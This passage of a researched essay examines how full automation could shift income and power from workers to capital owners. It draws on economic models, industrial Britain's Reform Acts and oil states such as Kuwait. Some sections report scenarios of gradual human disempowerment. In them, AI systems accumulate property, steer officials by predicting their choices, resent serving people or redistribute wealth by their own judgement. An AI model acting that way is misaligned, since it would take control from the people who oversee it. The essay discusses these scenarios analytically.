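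Real estate, typically their own homes, makes up about half of what the poorer half of Americans own. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house near Kansas City is almost the worst asset to hold when machines take over the work, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and the richest people of the future won't want to live in it. Small investors can't buy many of the assets that would gain most. They are mostly shut out of private firms, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

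Trammell and Patel estimate that the Gini coefficient for income would settle at around 0.95 even if everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and had no bad luck. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the rich saved more and earned higher returns, as they do now, inequality would keep growing.

People who start with nothing can now work, save some of their wages and catch up a little. With little or no wage income, they would lose this way to catch up, and a family that spent its inheritance could almost never recover. Poor countries would lose a similar way to catch up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import equipment and put underused workers to better use.

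Money would also buy talent more reliably than it does now. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* gives the example of the rocket company Blue Origin, which started two years before SpaceX and had much more money for most of its history, but still lost to it badly. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, had $4.7 billion in 2000, but he couldn't simply turn it into a team as good as SpaceX's. An owner who could buy machines as able as the best engineers wouldn't have to persuade engineers to join, or care what they think of the project.

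### Whether capital would accumulate that far

The 1,000-fold increase in the table is an assumption, and the economist Brian Albrecht doubts it. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that the labour share can approach zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task at which people have a comparative advantage, or if capital keeps growing forever. People build new machines only if the return covers the value the machines lose and compensates for waiting, which he estimates takes 3 to 5 per cent a year. A chip loses value quickly because next year's chip is better. If it loses 30 per cent a year, investors need a return of about 33 per cent, however many machines already exist.

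This makes a large difference in the example. Suppose a unit of capital costs as much as the economy's initial annual output. With an elasticity of 3, the return starts at 40 per cent and falls towards 25 per cent as machines accumulate. It drops below 33 per cent when capital has only about tripled. Investment in extra machines stops at that point, with the labour share at 41 per cent and wages up by a fifth.

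But if engineers then make machines that are twice as productive for the same price, the return never falls below about 50 per cent, and accumulation continues. Much therefore depends on whether machines become more useful faster than they become obsolete. Albrecht notes that the same technical progress drives both. He thinks the economy could settle, or at least spend a long time, at a point where owners receive 50 to 70 per cent of income, but says he has "no idea" which conditions will hold.

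His objection weakens Trammell and Patel's literal forecast more than it weakens the worry about power. Workers would still have plenty of leverage with a labour share of 40 per cent. But in the example, by the time the share has fallen to 13 per cent, still well above zero, they have lost most of their power to harm the owners by striking.

Land, energy or minerals might also run short and stop the machines from multiplying. Owners of natural resources currently receive about 5 per cent of the world's income, by Trammell and Patel's figures, and their share has not been rising. If resources did become the bottleneck, machine owners would have to give up part of their income to the owners of land and mines, few of whom are wage earners.

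Strong competition between AI companies would make AI-made goods cheaper and everyone with an income better off, but it might not stop the labour share from falling. The railways are a good precedent for customers getting the benefit. Trammell and Patel point out that railways enriched the people who bought and sold goods much more than the people who owned the track. However, the table already assumes full competition, with no monopoly profits, and the labour share still falls to 1.5 per cent when the elasticity is 3.

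### Work that people want people to do

Some work is valuable because a person does it. Even if a robot could play the cello perfectly, much of the audience at a concert would still come to hear a human cellist. Trammell uses another formula to show how much this preference could matter. In it, a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is now the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human-made ones. However much people have, machine-made goods can give them at most 10 units of satisfaction and human-made goods at most 1.

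People can spend a larger share of their money on human work as machines become more abundant. If labour (L) stays at 1, that share is 9 per cent when capital (K) is 1, 52 per cent when K is 5, and about 99 per cent when K is 10. By then people have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth next to nothing, while concerts are as scarce as ever. Trammell thinks most standard models of automation underrate this possibility.

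He still expects the labour share to fall towards zero, mainly because companies keep inventing new products rather than just making more of the same ones. Original Coca-Cola had over half of American soft-drink sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth today. Restricting its supply would not have preserved its share, because other firms kept inventing new drinks. Similarly, an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend all their extra money on singers, but they bought cars and smartphones instead.

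Time is another obstacle. A passenger can take only one taxi at a time, so a wealthy passenger who prefers a driverless taxi will not take one with a driver even if it is free. Some machine-made goods and services, such as weapons and legal services, may never become plentiful enough to lose their value, because people want more of them than their opponents have.

Trammell grants that people pay more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play better. But the arts, entertainment and recreation industry makes up 1.1 per cent of the American economy, so it would have to grow enormously to sustain workers' share of income. Even then, most of the money might go to a few stars, and the typical worker's share would still collapse.

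If he is too pessimistic, and half of all income goes to cooks, musicians, teachers and carers, people would keep their incomes and some connection between effort and reward. They would also keep some bargaining power, but less than one would expect from their incomes. A strike at a restaurant would inconvenience the factory owners who eat there, but it wouldn't stop their factories or the machines that guard them. As long as families could vote, teachers and carers would have more influence, because their strikes would disrupt millions of households.

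Trammell and Patel suggest that people might not need economic leverage, because power can also come from the ability to destroy things. They argue that AI may spread this ability widely, for instance by making it easier to engineer a virus. With some imagination, they think, a society could give everyone enough of this power to demand a say, but not enough to cripple the world. A researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied beneath the essay that a virus kills people and leaves machines unharmed. If the threat did work, he added, a state would have good reason to keep its population small and closely guarded. His objection seems right about viruses, and Trammell and Patel do not explain how anyone would hand out the right amount of destructive power.

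### Whether the owners would stay in charge

The argument so far assumes that owners keep what they own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks they also rely on several unstated ones. Humans have to survive, remain the main holders of capital, and make sensible decisions about it when machines outthink them. Courts have to respect private property on any scale, up to the ownership of galaxies. For a tax to solve the problem, a working human government has to be able to collect it.

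Mowshowitz is especially doubtful that humans would remain the main owners. An AI system that runs a business needs to buy, sell and sign contracts, and the easiest way to allow this is to let it own property. Systems instructed to earn the highest return would then accumulate the most. He thinks it will be hard for AI systems to do business if the law forbids them to own anything.

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares human shareholders to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned nearly all the capital, controlled politics and lived on rents. Beren thinks that if humans owned everything at the start of a peaceful transition, all of humanity would be in that position, above a population of productive machines, but that by default it would not last. The comparison is slightly inexact, because new industrialists displaced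 the aristocrats by getting rich in ways the aristocrats had neglected, while human owners could buy shares in whatever was growing. Those owners would need honest information about what to buy, though, and most of their information would come from the machines.

In Borretti's *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the owners lose everything in two steps. First the state takes their property. In his scenario machines do all the work and fight the wars, so the owners have no function, and their wealth consists of documents that the state chooses to honour. When the state needs their factories for a war, it seizes them. The owners sue, but they have no army, and the many people whom machines have replaced will not defend them. Governments that confiscate property today usually get poorer because managers and engineers stop trying, but obedient machines would work for the new owner.

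In the second step, the officials lose control as well, because states that leave more decisions to machines gain an advantage over their rivals. Kulveit and colleagues give much the same reason. Eventually the president chooses from a list of options that a machine has written, and the machine can predict which one he will pick. Borretti also thinks a superintelligent system would come to resent serving people. This is much more speculative, but his argument doesn't need it, since he says that people would have masters they could not resist even if the system obeyed perfectly.

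The first step is more original than the second, but also more doubtful. It assumes that the state and the owners are separate and that the state holds all the weapons. But if the owners' companies build and update the state's machines, they may be able to disable the drones sent to seize their factories. The rich could also control the government before any crisis comes. Borretti calls this the crux, and thinks the rich have less political power than people believe.

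Ownership could also stop mattering in gentler ways. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* raises the possibility that benevolent superintelligent systems might equalize wealth, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. The writer is not optimistic, because the companies building these systems would first have to tell them to follow their own moral judgement.

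If any of these writers is right, the household would not be much safer owning shares than receiving a dividend at the directors' discretion. Shares would give it more legal rights, but those rights would protect it only as long as someone had the power and the motive to enforce them.

### What the state would live on

Whoever enforces those rights has to be paid, and governments currently get much of their money from taxing people's work. Personal income tax brings in almost a quarter of tax revenue in the average OECD country (OECD, 2025), although part of that comes from pensions and investments. Employers and workers also pay social security contributions on wages. Together these taxes took 35.1 per cent of the cost of employing an average single worker in 2025, the highest since 2016, according to *Taxes on wages hit 10-year high across OECD countries* (The Irish Times, 2026).

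If every worker paid at that rate, and wages were 60 per cent of GDP as at the start of the example, taxes on work would raise 21 per cent of GDP. The OECD's *Revenue measures* puts total tax revenue at 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024. Labour's actual share of tax revenue must be lower than the 62 per cent these figures imply, because many people earn less than the average and pay lower rates, but about half is a reasonable guess.

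In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate how much a tax on labour could raise as labour's share of output falls. If s is that share and ε measures how strongly people's hours respond to their pay, the tax can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent. When the share is 13 per cent, the maximum is 12 per cent, and the government would have to take 94 per cent of people's pay to raise it.

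Even a modest tax on wages would still raise far more than it does now, because output in the second row of the table is 97 times higher. Like its workers, the state would be much richer than before but would have much less relative to the owners.

Korinek and Lockwood expect the tax system to change in two stages. In the first, labour matters less, but people still consume most of what the economy produces, so the government taxes consumption. An owner who spends a million dollars on a yacht pays the tax whether the money came from work or from robots. They calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5 per cent could replace all current American taxes. People can evade such a tax or make more things at home, and if this limits how much it can raise, Korinek and Lockwood would add some tax on the returns to capital.

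In the second stage most output goes into building more machines, either because a few owners already have everything they want or because AI systems are pursuing their own aims. Nobody consumes this output, so a tax on consumption would not cover it. Korinek and Lockwood compare the machines to a growing tree, from which people can take more now or leave more to grow. In their simplest model the best tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent a year. With other standard assumptions it is 11 per cent.

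Economists disagree more about taxing capital while people still have jobs. Trammell and Patel want a steep, progressive tax on it. Albrecht replies that workers would end up paying. If savers insist on a certain after-tax return, they respond to the tax by investing in fewer machines until the return recovers, and wages fall because workers have less machinery. This effect is stronger when capital can multiply and move more easily, as Trammell and Patel say it will.

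Taxing consumption in the first stage, as Korinek and Lockwood prefer, avoids that problem and could keep people's standards of living close together. But Trammell and Patel point out, in a note added to their essay, that a flat consumption tax would not stop capital from ending up in very few hands. The household could live as well as the directors and still have no vote on the board.

### A treasury with few taxpayers

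A government that lives on taxes from AI companies would also have to be careful not to upset them. If four companies each provided 15 per cent of a country's revenue, one of them could threaten to build its next data centres abroad unless the finance minister dropped an inquiry into its conduct. If it carried out the threat, the government could eventually lose that 15 per cent. A hundred million wage earners could do much more damage, but they can't easily coordinate, and most of them don't want to emigrate.

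Companies could carry out this threat faster than they can now. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its taxes, the investor puts all new investment into the other. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, it takes around a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the high-tax one. If capital earns 100 per cent, it takes no more than a year. Factories that need no workers could go almost anywhere, perhaps even to international waters or into space.

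Governments could agree on a common tax and punish countries that undercut it. The United States forced Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy in 2010 by threatening foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax. This worked because Switzerland's economy was much smaller than the American one. Under full automation, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. Land and minerals can't be moved abroad, and taxing them does little harm, but they earn only 5 per cent of income, so a tax on them can't replace revenue worth a third of GDP.

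The companies would depend on the state too. They would need it to enforce their contracts and stop their rivals from robbing them, and three of the four might welcome the fourth's removal. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that rich citizens already support a legal system that makes other rich citizens pay their taxes, because each would face the same punishment. They think such an arrangement could last, but understand why people might want something firmer than "a carefully constructed game among the wealthy".

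Korinek and Lockwood's preferred tax, a heavy one on monopoly profits, makes the dependence worse in one respect. They argue that a company earning more than it needs to justify its investment will keep investing after the state takes the excess. The economic reasoning is hard to fault, but a finance ministry that relied on those profits would lose revenue whenever the competition authorities broke up a monopoly or let in a cheaper rival.

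## Britain, 1780 to 1918: from productivity to wages to votes

In industrial Britain, machines made the country richer when hardly any workers could vote. Output per worker rose for decades before pay caught up, and most workers got the vote a generation or more after that. Economists who worry about AI often treat the delay in pay as a warning. More hopeful people can point out that workers eventually got both the money and the vote. Whether that could happen again depends on how much of it happened because employers and rulers needed or feared ordinary people.

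### Sixty years of slow pay

In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named the first delay, between productivity growth and wage growth, after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich while wage earners stayed poor. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (pay adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 per cent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

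Allen had to assemble these series from other people's estimates. For output, he took the economic historian Charles Feinstein's figure for GDP in 1830 and extended it backwards with an index that covers only a handful of years, filling in the years between. For pay, he divided Feinstein's series of manual workers' earnings by a cost-of-living index and added 14 per cent to allow for better-paid salaried and self-employed people. He then multiplied pay by the number of people at work to get total wages. He estimated total rent in a similar way and treated the rest of GDP as profit, so any error in his estimates of output or pay also affects the profit figure. By this method, profits grew from about 20 per cent of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth.

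Nicholas Crafts, who helped to make the output index, thinks both headline numbers are wrong. In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), he calculates that Allen's method gives a rise in output per worker of 39 per cent, not 46. He also points out that the 12 per cent rise in real wages comes from Feinstein's original cost-of-living index, and that the revised index Allen actually used gives 18 per cent. With both corrections, wages grew nearly half as much as productivity, rather than about a quarter as much.

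Other wage series almost close the gap. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf put the rise in real wages over the same sixty years at 35 per cent. Gregory Clark puts it at 46.5 per cent, which would mean that pay grew faster than output. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some parts and worse in others, and that an index combining the best parts of both is much closer to Feinstein's. Even Clark's series shows a pause in wage growth, though a milder one. Clark also believes that the economy was larger in 1801 than others think, and so grew less afterwards. Allen objects that Clark infers this from rents on newly let property, which rose faster than average rents during the inflation of the Napoleonic Wars. Crafts sides with Allen on pay and sees no good reason to prefer the series with faster wage growth.

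Crafts disagrees with Allen about whether workers' share of national income fell. Suppose a spinner earns ten shillings a week in both 1800 and 1830, but in 1830 she spins twice as much yarn and it sells for half the price. The mill takes in the same money for her week's work and pays her the same part of it, so her share hasn't changed. If bread costs what it did before, though, she is no better off. Crafts thinks something like this happened across the economy, because the price of exports such as cotton cloth fell quickly, so foreign customers received part of the gain. He estimates that labour's share rose from 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860, whereas Allen estimates that it fell to 44 per cent. Crafts also finds that profits grew, from 17 per cent of national income in 1770 to 31 per cent in 1860, but at the expense of landlords.

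Crafts concludes that Britain's industrialisation is a poor precedent for AI taking income from workers. Productivity grew by less than 0.4 per cent a year in the sixty years after 1770, far below the growth people expect from superintelligence. But his averages include some people who did very badly. He reports that handloom weavers' weekly earnings rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805, when mechanical spinning had made yarn plentiful, and that power looms had brought them back to 75 by 1830. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850, and most of the trade had gone by the time wages in general caught up.

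### Why pay caught up

Allen explains the recovery in wages by the growth of capital, with no role for votes or strikes. New methods made each worker more productive, but the country needed more mills, houses and railways to use them. Capital was scarce, so its return rose from about 10 per cent a year to over 20. Workers on average saved nothing, while capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so investment rose with profits. By about the middle of the nineteenth century there was enough capital to match the new methods, and from then on wages rose along with output.

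When Allen reruns his model without population growth, the lag in wages nearly disappears, because owners no longer have to equip a growing workforce. The model also dates the recovery correctly, although Allen fitted it only to the division of income in 1770 and 1860. In his figures, labour's share fell from 68 per cent to 58 per cent between those years, but in Crafts's it fell only from 61 to 60. If Crafts is right, there was hardly any fall to explain, and the model's success is less impressive.

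The recovery in Allen's model depends on machines being poor substitutes for people. He estimates an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2 in 1810, far below 1, the level above which adding machines lowers labour's share. Owners who put their profits into new mills needed people to work in them, so they ended up competing for workers. If the mills had needed no workers, the owners could have kept reinvesting without raising anyone's pay.

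### Who got the vote, and when

Before 1832, large landowners effectively chose the members of Parliament for many places, and Manchester had no member. Four Reform Acts widened the electorate. The percentages in the table are approximate. Until 1918, when women first voted for Parliament, the share of all adults who could vote was about half the share of men.

| Reform Act | Main group that gained the vote | Men who could vote afterwards | All adults who could vote afterwards |
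|---|---|---|---|
| (Before 1832) | | 12% | 6% |
| 1832 | Middle class | 17% | 9% |
| 1867 | Urban working class | 33% | 16% |
| 1884 | Farm labourers | 55% | 27% |
| 1918 | The remaining men and most women over 30 | Nearly all | Most |

Roughly 10 to 13 per cent of men in England could vote before 1832, though the figure is uncertain. It assumes that about a quarter of the population were adult men, and it uses estimates cited by Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, of between 344,000 and 450,000 voters among 14 million people. Basu, Boix and colleagues, in *Democratizing from Within*, say that fewer than 5 per cent of men could vote, which looks too low.

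Urban workers' pay had been rising for about 25 years when they got the vote in 1867, and farm labourers didn't get it until 1884. Workers evidently didn't need the vote to become better off, but it probably helped them to bargain, since Parliament recognised trade unions and legalised strikes after the 1867 reform.

### Fear of the labourers

In August 1830 farm labourers began rioting near Sevenoaks in Kent. Threshing machines had destroyed much of their winter work, and the harvests had been poor. Over the next few months they and others burned haystacks, broke machines and sent threatening letters signed with the name of an imaginary Captain Swing. The Swing riots peaked between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was effectively a referendum on a bill to reform Parliament, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed.

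Aidt and Franck used this timing to test whether fear of revolution helped bring about reform. They mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many occurred within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Then they compared the counts with the share of each constituency's seats that reformers (the Whigs and their Radical allies) won in 1831, allowing for past results, local occupations, the type of constituency and the influence of patrons. Each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point rise in the reformers' share.

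In the average constituency, that share rose from 42.9 per cent in 1830 to 56.6 per cent in 1831. Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 per cent. They call this about half of the increase, though it is closer to two fifths. When they match constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the riots explain about three quarters of the increase.

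Riots may have been more common in places that were already moving towards or away from the Whigs for some other reason. To deal with this, Aidt and Franck use the fact that the unrest spread along the roads from Sevenoaks. The walking time from there to a town affected how many riots happened in the town, but shouldn't otherwise have affected how it voted. With this method, they estimate an effect of 2.5 points per riot, or 24 points for a constituency with the average nine or ten riots. That is far more than the whole swing, and would mean the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots. Distance from Sevenoaks is also hard to separate from being in the south-east. When Aidt and Franck control for latitude and longitude, distance becomes a poor predictor of riots.

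Still, the number of riots near a constituency doesn't predict how it had voted in 1830, before most of the riots, and riots 50 to 75 kilometres away had no detectable effect. We can be fairly confident that the riots helped the reformers, but the size of their effect is much less certain.

The Whig government sent troops against the labourers, who gained nothing from the 1832 Act and could not vote for another half century. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters saw limited reform as a way to keep radical politicians from joining forces with the poor. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite gives the vote to the people it fears, but in 1832 fear of farm labourers helped shopkeepers get it.

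This is mildly encouraging for people whom AI replaces, because landowners and farmers feared the labourers even though machines were already taking over the labourers' work. But the rioters had overwhelmed the local militia and it took troops to stop them, and rioters would be less likely to get that far if machines did the policing. It is also discouraging that people in 1831 seem to have reacted only to violence close to home, because the owners of AI could live far from anyone they had put out of work.

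### Sewers and swing voters

Some of the elite wanted reform for their own reasons. Whig leaders had favoured it long before the riots, partly because they expected the property owners who gained the vote to support them. Lizzeri and Persico (2004) argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* that a majority of existing voters could gain from a larger electorate even if people without the vote posed no threat.

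An invented town with eleven voters illustrates the reasoning. Four always vote Whig, four always vote Tory, and three could go either way. Whoever wins has £99 of public money to spend, and can either share it among the three waverers, who would get £33 each, or build a sewer worth £12 to every household. The waverers prefer the cash, so both candidates promise it, and the eight loyal voters get nothing. If another 99 householders get the vote, and 30 of the 110 voters are waverers, the same money would give each waverer only £3.30, so the candidate who promises the sewer wins. The eight loyal voters, a majority of the original eleven, are better off with the sewer, so they would have voted to extend the vote.

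British cities badly needed sewers in the 1830s. Life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, and a cholera epidemic killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832. Diseases that started among the poor in the east of London also killed people in the west. Local governments' share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, clean water and paved roads. Welfare spending fell from 2 per cent of GDP in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. This suggests that the main purpose of reform was not to buy off the poor, since that would probably have raised welfare spending.

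These figures show how governments spent money, but not why members of Parliament voted for reform. Cities growing so fast might have built sewers anyway. Lizzeri and Persico also point out that welfare spending did rise after the 1890s, and that legal unions probably raised wages in the meantime. They think the threat of revolution could also help explain the reforms.

Of the explanations for reform, the one in which the elite extended the vote to keep politicians honest is the most likely to still apply under full automation, because it doesn't require the elite to want anything from the excluded or to fear them. It does require an elite that already holds elections and shares some serious problem with everyone else. Owners of superintelligence who had their own doctors, water and guards would share fewer problems with the public than a London merchant did in 1832. They might also find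 a way to keep politicians honest without giving millions of other people a vote.

*The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* describes a related group of theories in which the elite shares power because it can't afford a valuable public project alone and needs other people to contribute. After full automation, the elite probably wouldn't have this reason to share power, since the owners of the machines could pay for the project themselves.

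### Conscripts and taxes on the rich

The vote did not by itself lead to heavy taxes on the rich. In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage used two centuries of data to compare how inheritance tax rates changed after countries extended the vote or raised mass armies with how they changed elsewhere over the same period. They found little evidence that wider voting rights raised the taxes and very strong evidence that mass mobilisation did. Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion about top income tax rates, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She counted a war as one of mass mobilisation if more than 2 per cent of the population served in the military.

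*The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that when a government forces poor men to risk their lives, people think it fair that the rich give up something too, and demand it. EuropeNow's review of their later book, *Taxing the Rich*, adds that supporters of taxes on the rich found themselves on the defensive as memories of the world wars faded.

The rich sometimes resist such demands. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin, 2020) argues that wealthy people press for lower taxes in wartime because they expect the war to destroy some of their property. Using data from up to 18 countries, it concludes that mass warfare raises taxes on the rich only where elites lack the economic resources to prevent it.

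Parliament passed the 1918 Reform Act in the last year of the First World War, so the need for soldiers may have helped extend the vote as well as raise taxes on the rich. These studies can't show whether it helped extend the vote, because they only measure taxes.

Whatever effect armies had on the vote, their effect on taxes depended on governments needing people, and it may already be disappearing. According to Canadians for Tax Fairness, an advocacy group, Scheve and Stasavage think that modern technology allows wars with fewer soldiers, so the old case for taxing the rich no longer persuades anyone. If machines did all the fighting, no one could argue that the rich should pay more because the poor had given their sons. The more general argument, that the rich should pay more when the state has treated them too favourably, could still apply to other favours, such as subsidies, but it would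 have to persuade the people with the power to set taxes.

### A single country

In March 1831, the reform bill passed its first big test in the House of Commons by 302 votes to 301. Aidt and Franck list five points at which the bill could have failed, but their statistics cover only one, the election that followed this vote. When the House of Lords blocked the bill, getting it through took further riots in the towns and a royal promise to create new lords. If a couple of members had voted the other way in March, Britain's elite might have held on to power.

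Comparing 244 constituencies helps with a single election, but nineteenth-century Britain as a whole is only one case. The four Reform Acts are not independent evidence either, because each changed the electorate that chose later Parliaments. Workers also benefited from cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate, though Allen thinks these mattered less than the growth of capital. The evidence on fear of revolution is the easiest to check in other places. Reforms followed the revolutions of 1848 in Europe, and Democratic Audit reports that Aidt and his co-authors found that threats of revolution led to democratic reform in Africa.

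Britain also had a working Parliament before it industrialised, so people without votes were asking to join an institution that already restrained the government. British employers continued to need workers even after they no longer needed handloom weavers.

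## Oil income in Kuwait, Norway and Alaska

British mill owners needed people to run their machines, but a fairly small number of engineers and drillers can produce nearly everything that an oil state exports. Drago and Laine based their idea of the intelligence curse on rentier states, which live on income from such exports.

Kuwait uses its oil income to give citizens generous benefits, but it has had no parliament since 2024. Norway puts its oil income into a public fund worth more than 400,000 dollars per person. Norwegians control the fund through elections but receive no direct payments from it. Alaska pays residents a share of its oil wealth every autumn, and elected politicians argue every year about how large the payment should be.

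### How far oil resembles AI

A government that raises 10 billion dollars a year by taxing the wages of a million citizens would lose about a billion dollars a year if a tenth of them emigrated. If it raised the same amount by selling oil, it would lose no revenue and have fewer people to look after. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies, or owned the AI itself, would be in much the same position as the one selling oil.

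But even an oil state needs people in ways that a fully automated one would not. In 1978 the shah of Iran had a large army, paid for mostly with oil money. Then the oil workers went on strike and cut off much of his income, and he fled the country a few months later. If machines had produced the oil and done the policing, he would not have had to worry about strikes or about soldiers changing sides.

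Oil states also depend on countries that run on human work. They sell to foreigners who earn wages, and some rely on foreign armies, as Kuwait did in 1991 when an American-led coalition drove out Iraqi troops. If AI ended the need for workers everywhere at once, there might be no outside governments left that depended on their own people.

Some differences between oil and AI favour the public. AI could help people read a budget or organise a campaign, which oil cannot do. It could also make most goods and services cheaper, so people might need less from the government. But oil states still need workers and soldiers, which gives people important leverage they would lack under full automation, so people would probably have less bargaining power then than they do in oil states.

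### Kuwait's benefits and its parliament

Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax. The state gives them free schooling and health care, helps them with housing, and employs most working citizens. In early 2011, as protests spread across the Arab world, the government gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about 3,500 dollars at the time) and more than a year of free staple foods. Officially, the gift marked two national anniversaries. That November, protesters angry about alleged corruption still stormed the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned.

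Around two thirds of the people living in Kuwait are foreigners. They do most of the work in private companies, but they cannot vote and the government can deport them, so they have even less say than citizens do. For citizens, these workers do what machines do for the household with the 180,000-dollar dividend. Most working citizens have office jobs with the state, so those outside the oil industry would gain little leverage by refusing to work.

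Kuwaitis nevertheless had more political power than their neighbours for a long time. Kuwait adopted a parliamentary system in 1962. The ruling Al Sabah family appoints the cabinet, and TRT World's *Kuwait political crisis deepens as parliament dissolved, elections expected* describes constant stand-offs between the cabinet and elected members of parliament. Political parties are illegal, but according to TRT World's *Kuwait's Parliament dissolved again, new polls in coming months*, the legislature has had more influence than similar bodies in other Gulf monarchies.

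Kuwaitis elected an assembly three times between September 2022 and April 2024. The opposition made gains in the first election, but the Constitutional Court annulled the result and restored the previous assembly, which the crown prince then dissolved. Voters elected another assembly in June 2023, and the same man, by then emir, dissolved it in February 2024. TRT World's *Kuwait’s Emir Sheikh Meshal accepts government’s resignation* reported turnout of 62 per cent in the April election.

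In May 2024 Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament again, this time also suspending several articles of the constitution for up to four years. According to Mehr News' *پارلمان کویت منحل شد*, he said that some people were trying to limit the ruler's powers, and that he would not let anyone misuse democracy to destroy the country. In June 2026, Al-Jarida's *«الدستورية» تحصن قانون تعليق العمل باللائحة الداخلية لمجلس الأمة* reported that the Constitutional Court had upheld a law suspending the assembly's internal rules.

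The emir has also narrowed the group of people who could vote if parliament came back. In August 2026 he barred naturalised citizens from voting and from standing for or serving in any parliamentary body, through a decree that Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) identifies as Decree-Law 79/2026. Until then they could vote once they had been citizens for 30 years, according to El Balad's *الكويت تلغي حق المتجنّسين في الانتخاب والترشح والتعيين بالهيئات النيابية*. Since 2024 the authorities have also revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, including all the women who had gained it through marriage since 1987. The authorities call this part of the emir's reforms, and in many cases cite forged documents or dual nationality.

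A government that is funded by oil and shares the income among its citizens saves money whenever it revokes someone's citizenship. Kuwait's government may be revoking people's citizenship for other reasons, but the prospect of losing their taxes gives it no reason to stop. People who lived on an AI dividend could be vulnerable in the same way, because even if the law fixed the size of the payment, somebody would still decide who was entitled to it.

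Some Kuwaitis may reasonably think the country is better off without the assembly. The infighting held up investment and reforms meant to make Kuwait less dependent on oil, while Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates got further with theirs. The state benefits have also continued. Someone who cares only about living standards could see this as a fair exchange, at least as long as the emir and his successors keep paying them.

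The suspension may also be temporary. Emirs suspended parliament in 1976 and in 1986, and both times it came back. The second return fits the general argument about leverage, because it followed Iraq's 1990 invasion, when the ruling family was in exile and needed the support of its citizens and of foreign governments. Al-Anba's *الذكرى الـ 64 لإقرار الدستور الحصن المنيع في مواجهة التحديات الداخلية والخارجية* (November 2026) celebrated the constitution's 64th anniversary and called it the social contract between the ruler and the people. Under the emir's time limit, parts of the constitution could stay suspended until 2028.

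### Does oil prevent democracy?

Kuwait might have lost its parliament for reasons that had little to do with oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether oil generally makes countries less democratic. He rated each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether the rating was lower where oil exports had made up more of GDP five years earlier. He allowed for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's democracy rating five years earlier. His estimate implies that a country with oil exports worth half its GDP would score about 1.7 points lower than a country with no oil exports that was alike in these other respects.

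Ross suggests several reasons for this. A government with oil can tax people lightly and spend generously, which gives them less to protest about. It can use the money to keep businesses and associations dependent on the state, so that independent groups never form. It can also pay for repression. In the 1990s, the government of the Republic of Congo used an oil boom to build up its armed forces and train a presidential guard. Finally, oil can make a country rich without giving many people the education and specialised jobs that have strengthened workers elsewhere. AI could plausibly have all of these effects, and the last would be much stronger if AI did the specialised jobs itself.

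Comparing countries is difficult because oil states differ from others in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so oil cannot explain the whole difference between Saudi Arabia and Norway. Researchers can partly solve this problem by comparing each country only with itself over time, which removes the influence of any national characteristics that stay the same. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

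*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) is based on this kind of comparison, using data going back to 1800. It examined 53 countries that relied heavily on oil or minerals. When resource income was higher, democracy tended to be weaker in 8 of them and stronger in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern. A statistical model of 163 countries also found no sign that oil harmed democracy, and some hint that it helped. Haber and Menaldo concluded that there was no resource curse.

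Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and disagreed. They pointed out that the study of the 53 countries had no control group. Oil countries did become more democratic on average after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster toward democracy, so oil may still have held the oil countries back.

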